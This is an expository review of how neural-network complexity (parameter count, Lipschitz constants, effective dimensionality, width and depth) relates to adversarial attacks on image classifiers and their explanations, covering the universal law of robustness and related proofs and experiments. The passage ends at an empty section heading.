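# Model complexity and the ease of adversarial attacks on neural networks and their explanations

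## What model complexity means, and what counts as an easy attack

A neural network that classifies images takes in the brightness values of the pixels and outputs a score for each class it has learned. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that someone with access to such a network can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network misclassifies it. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Other attacks keep the prediction the same but change its explanation. For example, they can make a heat map meant to show which pixels mattered highlight the wrong ones.

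Researchers have long disagreed about whether more complex networks are easier or harder to attack, and there is published evidence on both sides. More parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could make a network easier to attack by giving it more ways to behave strangely between the examples it learned from, or harder to attack by giving it more freedom to keep the boundaries between classes well away from those examples. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things when they call a network "complex" or an attack "easy".

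### Kinds of complexity

The simplest measure is the parameter count, which depends largely on a network's depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of units or channels in each layer). In a network of fully connected layers, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth roughly doubles it, so a wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one can have the same count. Many modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have many more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Parameter count, depth and width are appealing measures in large part because anyone can read them off the design before training starts.

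Regularization changes a model's complexity without changing its number of parameters. The most common form is weight decay, which adds a penalty during training that grows with the squares of the weights. A larger penalty makes the weights smaller, which limits how sharply the model's scores can change as the input changes.

Other measures describe the function that comes out of training. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

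|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the function's top speed. A local Lipschitz constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input, which is what matters when the attacker may make only small changes. Global bounds are easy to get for a whole network, by multiplying the bounds of its layers, and they are often too loose to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for eight layers of AlexNet, an early image network, and the product of those eight numbers is about 790,000. As Szegedy and colleagues themselves pointed out, a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small enough one rules them out.

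Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the input changes, and the Hessian matrix of second derivatives describes it. A linear function has no curvature, however steep it is. Curvature matters most for attacks on explanations.

Effective dimensionality is the least intuitive of these measures. It is an attempt to count only those parameters that the data has pinned down. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, take the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the parameters (a different matrix from the one for curvature, which concerns the input), find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₖ, and compute

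N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

for some fixed positive constant z. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. With z = 1, a model whose three parameters have eigenvalues 99, 1 and 0.01 has an effective dimensionality of about 1.5. In a small network with 2,181 parameters, Maddox and colleagues moved the parameters a long way along the 500 flattest directions, and the classifier still labelled every point as before. A step a hundredth as long, along the three steepest directions, substantially changed its boundary. They also trained convolutional networks of many widths and depths. Among those that fitted the training data almost perfectly, wide and shallow networks had a higher effective dimensionality than deeper ones, even at equal parameter counts. The number does depend on how one writes the network down, so it is only safe for comparing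 models with the same parameterization.

Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in their local Lipschitz constants and in how easy they are to attack. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained one small convolutional network several times on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One version had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, which means attacking the network as it learns and training it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. Both versions have the same architecture, hence the same number of parameters, and similar accuracy on clean digits (99.2% and 99.3%). But the average local Lipschitz constant was 67.25 after ordinary training and 8.84 after adversarial training. Under attack, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary version got 59.8% of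 the digits right and the adversarially trained one 97.2%.

The same holds on other data. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, compares networks of a single architecture and finds that the ordinarily trained one is the least smooth at every layer. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a network trained with a penalty on steep slopes had smaller local Lipschitz estimates than an ordinary one and failed less often at every attack size tried, from 1/256 to 1/2.

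Suppose the score of the right class leads every other score by at least g, and no score changes faster than the Lipschitz constant L. Over a distance r, the leading score can fall by at most Lr and a rival can rise by at most Lr, so the prediction cannot change until 2Lr reaches g. The margin, meaning the distance from the input to the nearest point that the model classifies differently, is therefore at least g/(2L). This bound depends on g as much as on L. Multiplying every score by ten makes both g and L ten times larger without changing any prediction, so L alone is only a rough guide to robustness. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, for example, the smoothest version of their small MNIST network, with a Lipschitz constant of 2.87, got 93.7% right under attack, less than the adversarially trained version, with a constant of 8.84.

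The measures can even point in opposite directions. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, compared several families of image classifiers and found that effective dimensionality mostly falls as the parameter count rises, with exceptions such as the ResNet family on the ImageNet photographs. They also found that a lower effective dimensionality tends to go with better accuracy under attack. A reader who counts parameters could take these networks as weak evidence that complexity protects, and a reader who counts effective dimensions could take the very same networks as evidence that it harms. (The link is a correlation, as Khachaturov and Mullins say, and they tested no very large models.)

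### Kinds of ease

Write f(x) now for the class that a network predicts for an input x, and y for the correct class. For a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, an adversarial example is an input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars measure the size of a change. The two usual choices are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ₂ norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, list other definitions of an adversarial example, including one that requires only that the prediction change and one that compares the prediction with the correct class of x′ instead of x. The choice of definition hardly matters when the classifier is accurate and the changes are tiny. It does matter for an inaccurate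 classifier, because an image that the network already gets wrong satisfies the formula above with no change at all.

A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs and may have to pay for each one. The number of queries to the model is therefore a natural measure of effort for a black-box attack.

With full access, the usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack within the budget turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the identity that ties them together:

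robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Ease of attack can also be measured without a budget, by finding the smallest change that succeeds on each input and reporting the median. Another measure, perturbation stability, ignores correctness and is the share of inputs whose predicted class no allowed change can alter. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) links the local Lipschitz constant directly to stability, and to robustness only through stability. Stability alone doesn't make a model robust, since a digit classifier that always answered "seven" would have perfect stability and a Lipschitz constant of zero, but a robust accuracy of about 10%.

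These measures can rank the same models differently. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, attacked eight models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One was a "noisy" model, which injects random noise into the network and averages the predictions, and another was a "certified" model, whose training aims at a mathematical guarantee of robustness. On clean images the noisy model is right 86.1% of the time and the certified one 66.3%. Against one white-box attack, the median smallest successful change was 0.018 per pixel for the noisy model and 0.016 for the certified one, so the noisy model was slightly harder to attack by this measure. But at a fixed budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, it was easier to attack, with 23.5% of its answers remaining correct, against 34.3% for the certified model. The median describes the image in the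 middle of the ranking, whereas the result at 8/255 depends on how many images need a larger change than that, and the certified model has more of them.

Success rate and robust accuracy can also rank models differently. When the attacker prepared images on a substitute network and tried them on these two models, the noisy model kept 62.0% accuracy under the simplest such attack and the certified model kept 57.5%. But by the identity above, the attack succeeded on roughly 28% of the images the noisy model had classified correctly, compared with only about 13% for the certified model.

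The attacker's knowledge can matter even more. Under the white-box attack, the noisy model scored 23.5%, far below the 48.3% of an adversarially trained model. Under an attack that could only query the model, up to 20,000 times, the noisy model scored higher, at 79.7% compared with 65.5%. Such an attack estimates the model's slope from its outputs, and Dong and colleagues suggest that the randomness in the noisy model's outputs makes those estimates useless.

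Even the budget alone can reorder a ranking. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, took small CIFAR-10 networks with the same kind of architecture but different training, and measured robust error, the share of test images that each got wrong under attack:

| Training | Error at ε = 1/255 | Error at ε = 4/255 | Error at ε = 8/255 |
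|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of all the methods compared at the smallest budget and the worst of the four robust methods at the largest. Risse and colleagues illustrate how this happens with two boundaries, one smooth and one squiggly, that both separate some toy data perfectly. At a budget of ε, the attacker succeeds on half the points against the smooth boundary and on none against the squiggly one. At 2ε, the attacker still succeeds on half the points against the smooth boundary, but on all of them against the squiggly one. Which boundary is more robust therefore depends on the budget, though most people would surely call the squiggly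 one complex. The remedy is to plot attack success against the budget, over a range wide enough that the attack eventually always succeeds, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes this in its checklist.

Nearly every experiment on this subject is limited by the difficulty of computing a network's true robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that this problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves it efficiently for all networks. Testing a network with an attack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, since a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed. If large models seem hard to attack, it may only be because the attack used works poorly on them. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but it is often low.

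### Too nonlinear, or too linear?

A classifier with no hidden layers might take 10,000 inputs, multiply each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and decide by whether the sum is above or below zero. Changing one input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so changing all 10,000 this way raises it by 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much, even though each input changes by the same amount. To flip the classification of an image with a score of 0.5, an attacker needs to shift each input by just over 0.005 against its weight's sign.

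This function has no curvature, and its Lipschitz constant in straight-line distance is exactly 1. In the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single input, the constant is 100, which is why the attack works. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a change of ε per input, the score moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even when the limit per input is fixed.

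Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found much the same tendency in practice. They trained 192 networks on the same kinds of pictures at four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and attacks became easier as resolution rose. They leave open whether high-dimensional geometry or the design of neural networks is responsible. Either way, comparing a small model with a bigger one that also takes bigger images can mislead, because both model size and image resolution differ.

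The linear example comes from an early dispute about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues had linked the odd behaviour of deep networks to their expressiveness, which is also what makes them succeed. They pictured adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling hardly ever hits but which lie close to nearly every image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues (Szegedy among them) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as many suspected. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easy to train, and small aligned changes then add up as they do in the example.

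If nonlinearity makes models vulnerable to adversarial attacks, simple models should be safer, but if linearity does, the simplest models are among the most vulnerable.

The 2013 experiments already contained evidence that fit the first view poorly. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change per pixel that reduced a model's accuracy on MNIST training images to zero. It was 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers, and 0.062 for a linear classifier with light weight decay, so the linear classifier was no safer. Stronger weight decay raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.1 and then 0.14, with the same number of parameters. Simplicity in the sense of regularization did increase resistance, but test error also rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%, compared with about 1.6% for the two networks.

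Goodfellow and colleagues made a network with hidden layers misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images by taking a single step along the signs of the slope, computed once, at a budget of 0.25. Such a crude step should usually miss adversarial examples if they sit in tiny scattered pockets. Further along the same direction, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed less often, 54.3% of the time, with a strongly nonlinear model built from units that each respond only near one point. That nonlinear model still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial images made against it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

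The arithmetic proves that adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity, but not that linearity explains all of them in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain some of the mistakes that different models share.

Part of their account also favours complexity. A linear classifier cannot be flat around each training image and still give different images different labels, but a network with a hidden layer can if the layer has enough units. Having enough units does not guarantee flatness, because ordinary training does not optimize for it. Adversarial training does, and in their experiment it cut the error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also widened the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, so it is hard to attribute all of the gain to the training method. But training on random noise of the same size left the error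 at 86% to 90%, as one would expect from the random signs in the linear example.

### Attacks on explanations

An explanation map rates each part of an input by its importance to the decision. The most basic map is the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel got slightly brighter. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) also describes explanations that compare the input with typical members of a class, and others that state rules. Feature visualization instead shows what one unit or feature of the network responds to, by synthesizing an image that activates it strongly. An older method picks out the real images that activate a unit most. When Szegedy and colleagues tried this with random combinations of units, the images looked just as meaningful as those for single units,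 which is a reason to interpret such images with some care even when nobody is attacking them.

Write g(f, x) for the explanation of model f at input x. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, set out the two basic ways to attack it. The attacker can change the input slightly, from x to x′, so that

f(x′) ≈ f(x) but g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x).

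Or the attacker can change the model, from f to f′, so that for all the inputs of interest

f′(x) ≈ f(x) but g(f′, x) ≠ g(f, x).

An attacker needs control over the model to change it, but not to change its input. The most obvious attacker with that control is an owner who wants the model to pass an audit with its accuracy nearly intact. Feature visualization doesn't explain any particular input, so an attacker has to change the model to manipulate the visualization. Vadillo and colleagues also consider attacks that change the label and the explanation together, or the label alone.

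For the linear classifier from before, by contrast, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. No change to an image can therefore alter its gradient map, even if that change easily flips the prediction. But changing the model can alter the map. If two pixels always have the same brightness in the data, moving some weight from one to the other changes the map without changing any prediction on the data.

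Ease of attack is also harder to define for explanations than for predictions. An attack on a prediction succeeds when the prediction changes, but explanation maps can differ by a little or a lot, so someone has to decide how much difference would mislead a person.

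## Proofs that a robust classifier needs more parameters

For some tasks, a classifier provably has to be more complex to be accurate under attack than on unmodified inputs. Nakkiran (2019) constructed two such tasks in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*.

### A task that defeats every linear classifier

In Nakkiran's first task, an input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the classifier has to recover a hidden label y, which is also +1 or −1. Each number independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A single number is a very weak clue to y, but with a long list, a classifier that takes the sign of the sum is almost never wrong. Among 100,000 numbers, for example, those that equal y outnumber the others by 2,000 on average, and chance typically moves this lead by only about 300.

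An attacker who can change each number by up to 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000, far more than the lead of 2,000, because small aligned changes add up, as in the linear example of the previous section. Random changes within the same limit shift the sum by only about 90.

Nakkiran proves that every other linear classifier, whatever its weights, also fails under this attack on at least a fixed share of inputs, however long the list is. Using fewer numbers limits the damage but lowers accuracy. A classifier that uses one number is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack, because a change of 1/2 cannot flip that number's sign. With three numbers, accuracy rises to 51.5%, but it drops to 13% under attack because all three must then match y.

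Yet a classifier can be both robust and accurate in this task if it rounds each number to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, and then adds up the results. The rounding undoes the attack completely, but it is not a linear operation. So the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this task comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, and Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice might have a similar cause.

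Rounding adds very little complexity, so the second task is designed to make the gap enormous. The input consists of n random bits and one extra number. The label is a function of the bits, and the extra number also encodes it as a signal of size ε. A simple classifier that uses only the extra number is always right. An attacker who can change the input by up to ε can erase that signal, so a robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits. Nakkiran chooses a function so irregular that no program can do much better than guessing unless its running time grows exponentially with n. A table of random labels is one such function, and for 100 bits it has about 10³⁰ entries.

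Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests imagining one that is merely too hard for networks of a given size. In these proofs, a "complex" classifier is one that is nonlinear or takes a long time to run, not one that has many parameters. The proofs establish that robustness can require this kind of complexity on tasks designed for the purpose.

### The universal law of robustness

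Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a far more general result that does involve the number of parameters. Suppose there are n training examples, each with an input of d numbers and a label y between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, so even the best possible predictor has an average squared error σ² > 0. A model fits below the noise level if its average squared error on the training examples is at most σ² − τ for some τ > 0, which it can achieve only by memorizing some of the noise.

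Take any class of models with p parameters. Under conditions explained below, it is very likely that every model in the class that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about

L ≳ (τ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where the sign ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. With about n parameters, L must be at least of order √d, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. To bring L down to a constant takes about nd parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, n parameters are enough to fit n labels, so fitting them smoothly costs d times as many.

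The condition on the inputs is called isoperimetry. It captures a peculiarity of high-dimensional space, which is that a function that changes slowly is nearly constant on nearly all of the data. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

for every t. Gaussian inputs, scaled to a typical length of 1, satisfy this with c = 1. In 784 dimensions, a function with L = 1 then strays from its average by 0.2 or more on at most about 3 inputs in 10 million, although two inputs typically lie 1.4 apart. Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes also qualify, and the theorem allows mixtures of such distributions, which look a little more like a data set with several classes. Nobody has shown that real images qualify.

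### Why the law holds

Suppose each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f be a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data. To fit every label, f has to equal +1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the rest. But by isoperimetry, f stays close to its average on most inputs. Either +1 or −1 is at least 1 away from that average, so f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Fitting every label requires about n/2 independent inputs to land where f takes this rare value, which happens with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), again leaving out constants.

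Any single function is very unlikely to fit the data, but training can choose among many. With M candidates, the chance that at least one fits is at most M · exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log M is at least about nd/L². A class with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine enough grid hardly changes the function. With k grid values per parameter there are kᵖ rounded functions, so log M is p · log k. Setting this equal to nd/L² and solving for L gives √(nd/p), up to the logarithm.

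The full proof also covers approximate fits and labels that are only partly random. Bubeck and Sellke show that a model's training error cannot fall below the noise level unless its outputs correlate with the noise, and then bound the probability of this correlation in the same way.

The noise is essential because, without it, the true function might be a smooth one in the class, and a small model could fit the data perfectly. Real data sets do contain noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets is inaccurate or mislabelled.

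A simple construction shows where the factor of d comes from. Random points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart, so one can center a smooth bump on each training input, with the label as its height, without the bumps overlapping. The sum of the bumps fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with n or d. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, for a total of n(d + 1) parameters. The law requires about nd parameters for a fit this smooth, so no proof could raise that requirement much. Bubeck and Sellke also match the law's bound for smaller parameter counts p, down to about n, by first projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions.

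### The law in numbers

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 colour values, so nd is 154 million. These figures probably overestimate how many parameters the law requires, because images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. The corners of an MNIST image, for instance, are nearly always black. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds with an effective dimension in place of d. This effective dimension is a property of the data, unlike the effective dimensionality of a model in the previous section. For MNIST they consider values between 15 and 150. They give no range for CIFAR-10, so the table uses the MNIST range for both.

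| Data set | Dimension | nd | √(nd/p) for 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 (every pixel) | 47 million | 6.9 |
| MNIST | 150 | 9 million | 3.0 |
| MNIST | 15 | 0.9 million | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 (every value) | 154 million | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 7.5 million | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.75 million | 0.87 |

For the same network, the law may therefore imply that the function must be steep or imply almost nothing, depending on a dimension that nobody knows how to measure properly.

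Bubeck and Sellke compare the MNIST figures with adversarial training experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the tens of thousands implied by one parameter per training example, although the jump occurred at a fifth of the law's lower estimate. Counting every pixel as a dimension would give a requirement about 15 times the size of the network that reached 95%.

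They call this comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant in straight-line distance, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. The noise level is also a guess, a couple of percent for MNIST. By the same reasoning, ImageNet would require 10 to 100 billion parameters. They raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because the networks were too small, since those trained robustly for the task at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

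In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) proved a version of the law with every constant written out. The factor in front is τ/512, where τ is at most 1, and the logarithm lowers the bound further. If MNIST were as concentrated as Gaussian data, the 6.9 in the table would become less than 0.01. A bound that low is uninformative, because any function that takes the values −1 and 1 at two points less than 2 apart already has a Lipschitz constant above 1. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the true value may be much closer to the one in the table. But the theorem only establishes how the requirement grows with n, d and p, and it can't show that a particular MNIST network is too small.

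### Which parameters count

A network can have many parameters that do little, and the law partly accounts for this. A weight that a convolutional network reuses at many positions counts once. If at most s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a logarithm. The law also applies to distillation, which means training a large network and then training a small one to imitate it. Bubeck and Sellke show that the size of the large network enters the bound only through a logarithm.

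The effect of depth is less clear. For networks with D layers and bounded weights, their bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which would favour using parameters for depth rather than width. But the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate, and they know of no example in which a deep network benefits from this factor.

The law needs a limit on the size of the parameters, since a single number with enough digits could encode an entire data set. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law. For two-layer networks, however, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that no limit is necessary and that a network with m hidden units must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m). Shmalo (2026) proved this up to a logarithmic factor in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. The proof covers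 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and other piecewise-linear units.

Such a network is linear except along flat creases, one for each ReLU unit, where its slope jumps. Different creases can't cancel each other, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can't jump by more than 2L. A smooth network therefore has only small jumps in slope, however large its weights are, which lets Shmalo round the function itself instead of its weights. The number of distinct creases is also a better measure of complexity than the number of units. The bound still holds with creases counted in place of units, as long as there are no more creases than data points. Smooth fitting therefore takes roughly one crease per data point, and redundant units that add no new crease don't relax the bound.

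### Data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption and allow any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. The bound then falls to about √(n/p), without the factor of d, so it requires only about n parameters. The proof is similar, but a slowly changing function no longer has to be nearly constant, so each training example rules out fewer candidates.

The factor of d can vanish in the extreme case where all inputs fall on n fixed points that are far apart and known in advance. A model can then have a bump built in at each point and store only the heights, which takes n parameters instead of n(d + 1).

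Wu and colleagues think that n may be the more realistic requirement, since models with about a million parameters, far fewer than the 154 million in the table, can fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 robustly. But an effective dimension of 15 or 20 would explain this equally well. Wu and colleagues also present their bound as confirming the conjecture for two-layer networks with moderate weights. However, the conjecture counts hidden units, and each unit has about d parameters, so their bound is weaker by a factor of √d.

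Their other theorem shows that any function that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about n^(1/d), no matter how many parameters it has. As the number of examples grows, they crowd together in the ball, and a function that memorizes noise has to move between different labels over shorter distances. The bound matters only when n is exponentially large in d. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.01 in 784 dimensions and 2.1 in 15, and the constants in the theorem make the actual bound far smaller.

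Both bounds rise with n, so more data makes a smooth fit harder. But Wu and colleagues also prove that for some distributions, any method that always returns a smooth function needs exponentially many examples to predict new data well.

Peter relaxes other assumptions and keeps the factor of √(nd/p). The law still holds for distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, provided that p is not too large compared with n, and for examples that depend on one another as successive states of a random process do. It extends to models with several outputs, such as a score for each class, although the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant can then shrink by a factor of the square root of the number of outputs.

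### From slopes to margins

The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere, so a large constant does not mean that a typical input is easy to attack. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels even if its average squared slope over the data is exponentially small. For a classifier, the constant also depends on the scale of the scores, as noted in the previous section.

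Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid both problems by using the expected margin, which is the average of the margin over all inputs. They consider a finite set of two-class classifiers and let p stand for the logarithm of their number, with p at least n. Suppose that some classifier's error rate on the training data is at least τ below the lowest error rate that any classifier in the set has on the whole distribution. Under isoperimetry and mild technical conditions, its expected margin S is then very likely to satisfy

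S < max{ (3K/τ) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/τ)) },

where K is a fixed constant. When p is close to n, both terms are of order 1/√d, so a typical input lies close to the boundary. Only when p reaches about nd does the formula allow an expected margin that doesn't shrink with d. This is the same exchange between n, d and p as before, but now for the average input.

The restriction to finite sets still allows networks whose weights are stored as 32-bit numbers, since these can take only finitely many values. For such networks, p in the formula is at most about 22 times the number of parameters. The rounding step of the proof is a problem for continuous weights, because almost identical scores can give opposite predictions nearly everywhere, as 0.001 · tanh(x) and −0.001 · tanh(x) do. Von Berg and colleagues therefore prove their continuous version for a different quantity, the average size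 of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This quantity can't exceed the expected margin, and rescaling the scores doesn't affect it.

### Margins in trained networks

The theorem sets an upper bound on the margin, and this bound grows with network size. The margins of trained networks need not grow with it, so von Berg and colleagues measured them. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths of 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They used ordinary training, without adversarial examples, until each network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

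To estimate the margin of a test image, they ran several attacks of increasing strength and recorded the smallest change that altered the prediction. On CIFAR-10, the average margin of the fully connected networks and their ratio of score to Lipschitz constant both rose with width and then levelled off. These results exclude the eight-layer network of width 128, because it had not reached 99% after 400 passes through the training data. Margins also rose with size in the convolutional networks and in MNIST networks built from units that jump between two values, which have no Lipschitz constant. Test accuracy followed the same pattern as the margins, but the usual norms of the weights did not.

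On MNIST, margins rose steadily with width in four-layer networks but fell at first in eight-layer networks. Von Berg and colleagues suspected that the fall came from differences in training time, because the narrow networks had needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% accuracy and the widest only two, and margins keep growing after a network has learned to classify its training images. When they trained every network for seven epochs, the margin rose with width throughout. It also rose, for sufficiently wide networks, when they extended the range to a width of 16,384. Comparisons of network size can therefore mislead when each network trains until it reaches the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this bias probably worked against the wide networks, which makes the rise there more convincing.

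The fully connected networks classified only about 50% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, though, so about half of the margins surround wrong answers and add nothing to robust accuracy. Attacks can also overestimate a margin, and if they do so more on wide networks, part of the rise could be an artefact. Some margins may instead be too small, because von Berg and colleagues recorded 2.0, the largest distance they had tried, when every attack failed. This happened for fewer than 10% of images, mostly with the largest networks.

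The experiments also don't test the formula closely. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network has about 1.3 million parameters at width 256 and about 36 million at width 2,048. The square root of p/(nd) grows more than fivefold between these widths, but the measured margins level off, even though 36 million is still well below nd, which is 154 million. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the margins level off because the best classifier available to such networks has a finite margin, and exceeding it would reduce accuracy.

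They also found a case in which more width reduced the margin. They trained four-layer networks of the same five widths on artificial 784-dimensional Gaussian data with two linearly separable classes. With a small variance, the margin rose with width and levelled off as before. With a large variance, which makes the data less concentrated and the constant c larger, the margin fluctuated and then fell for the widest networks. All of these networks fitted at least 99% of their training data, so the benefit of width seems to depend on the data as well as the network.

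### Robustness on new data

The law is about fitting the training examples, but a user cares about robust generalization, meaning whether a model that withstands attacks on its training examples also withstands them on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the law and robust generalization as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address it.

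Their first step is to show that memorizing noise creates a gap. On new data, no model can have an average squared error below σ², with or without an attack. On the training data, an attacker who can move an input by a distance ρ changes the output by at most Lρ. If the training error without an attack is R, the error under attack is therefore at most (√R + Lρ)², and the gap between new data and training data is at least

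σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

If σ² is 0.25, R is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.04, so the gap is at least 0.21. A smooth model can therefore look robust on its training data and still do badly on new data, because it has memorized labels that are partly random. If Lρ is 0.4 instead, the formula gives zero, so it doesn't guarantee a gap.

Such a gap requires a rich enough class of functions, and a class of smooth functions is rich enough only if L is sufficiently large. More and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same bound Wu and colleagues found without considering attacks. When they consider only functions with a small error under attack on the whole distribution, the bound changes to depend on the attacker's radius ρ and on a term √(r/n), where r limits that error.

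Neither version includes the number of parameters, p. The argument uses only the geometry of smooth functions, and More and colleagues note that including p would require a further assumption, such as isoperimetry. They report no experiments. Their results therefore don't show that a larger network generalizes more robustly, and that question remains open.

### Necessary but not sufficient

In every version of the law that involves p, a model that fits the noise and either is smooth or has large margins must have many parameters. The converse does not follow, because a large network can usually compute everything that a smaller one of the same kind can, including its fragile solutions. Adding parameters therefore makes a smooth solution possible without ruling out fragile ones. Whether training finds the smooth solution depends on the architecture and the initial weights.

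For some architectures, adding parameters provably doesn't make them robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second is trained. In their setting, and by their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust at any size. Bombari and colleagues also studied a model that approximates a network whose weights change only slightly during training. With a suitable activation function, this model does become robust once p reaches about nd, which is consistent with the law.

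The law of robustness does not apply to a small model that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one could stop training when the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which stopping early improved robustness. The choice of smoothness measure also matters. When smoothness is measured by the Barron norm, a two-layer network can be as small and as smooth as possible at the same time.

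## How width, depth and initial weights change a network's sensitivity

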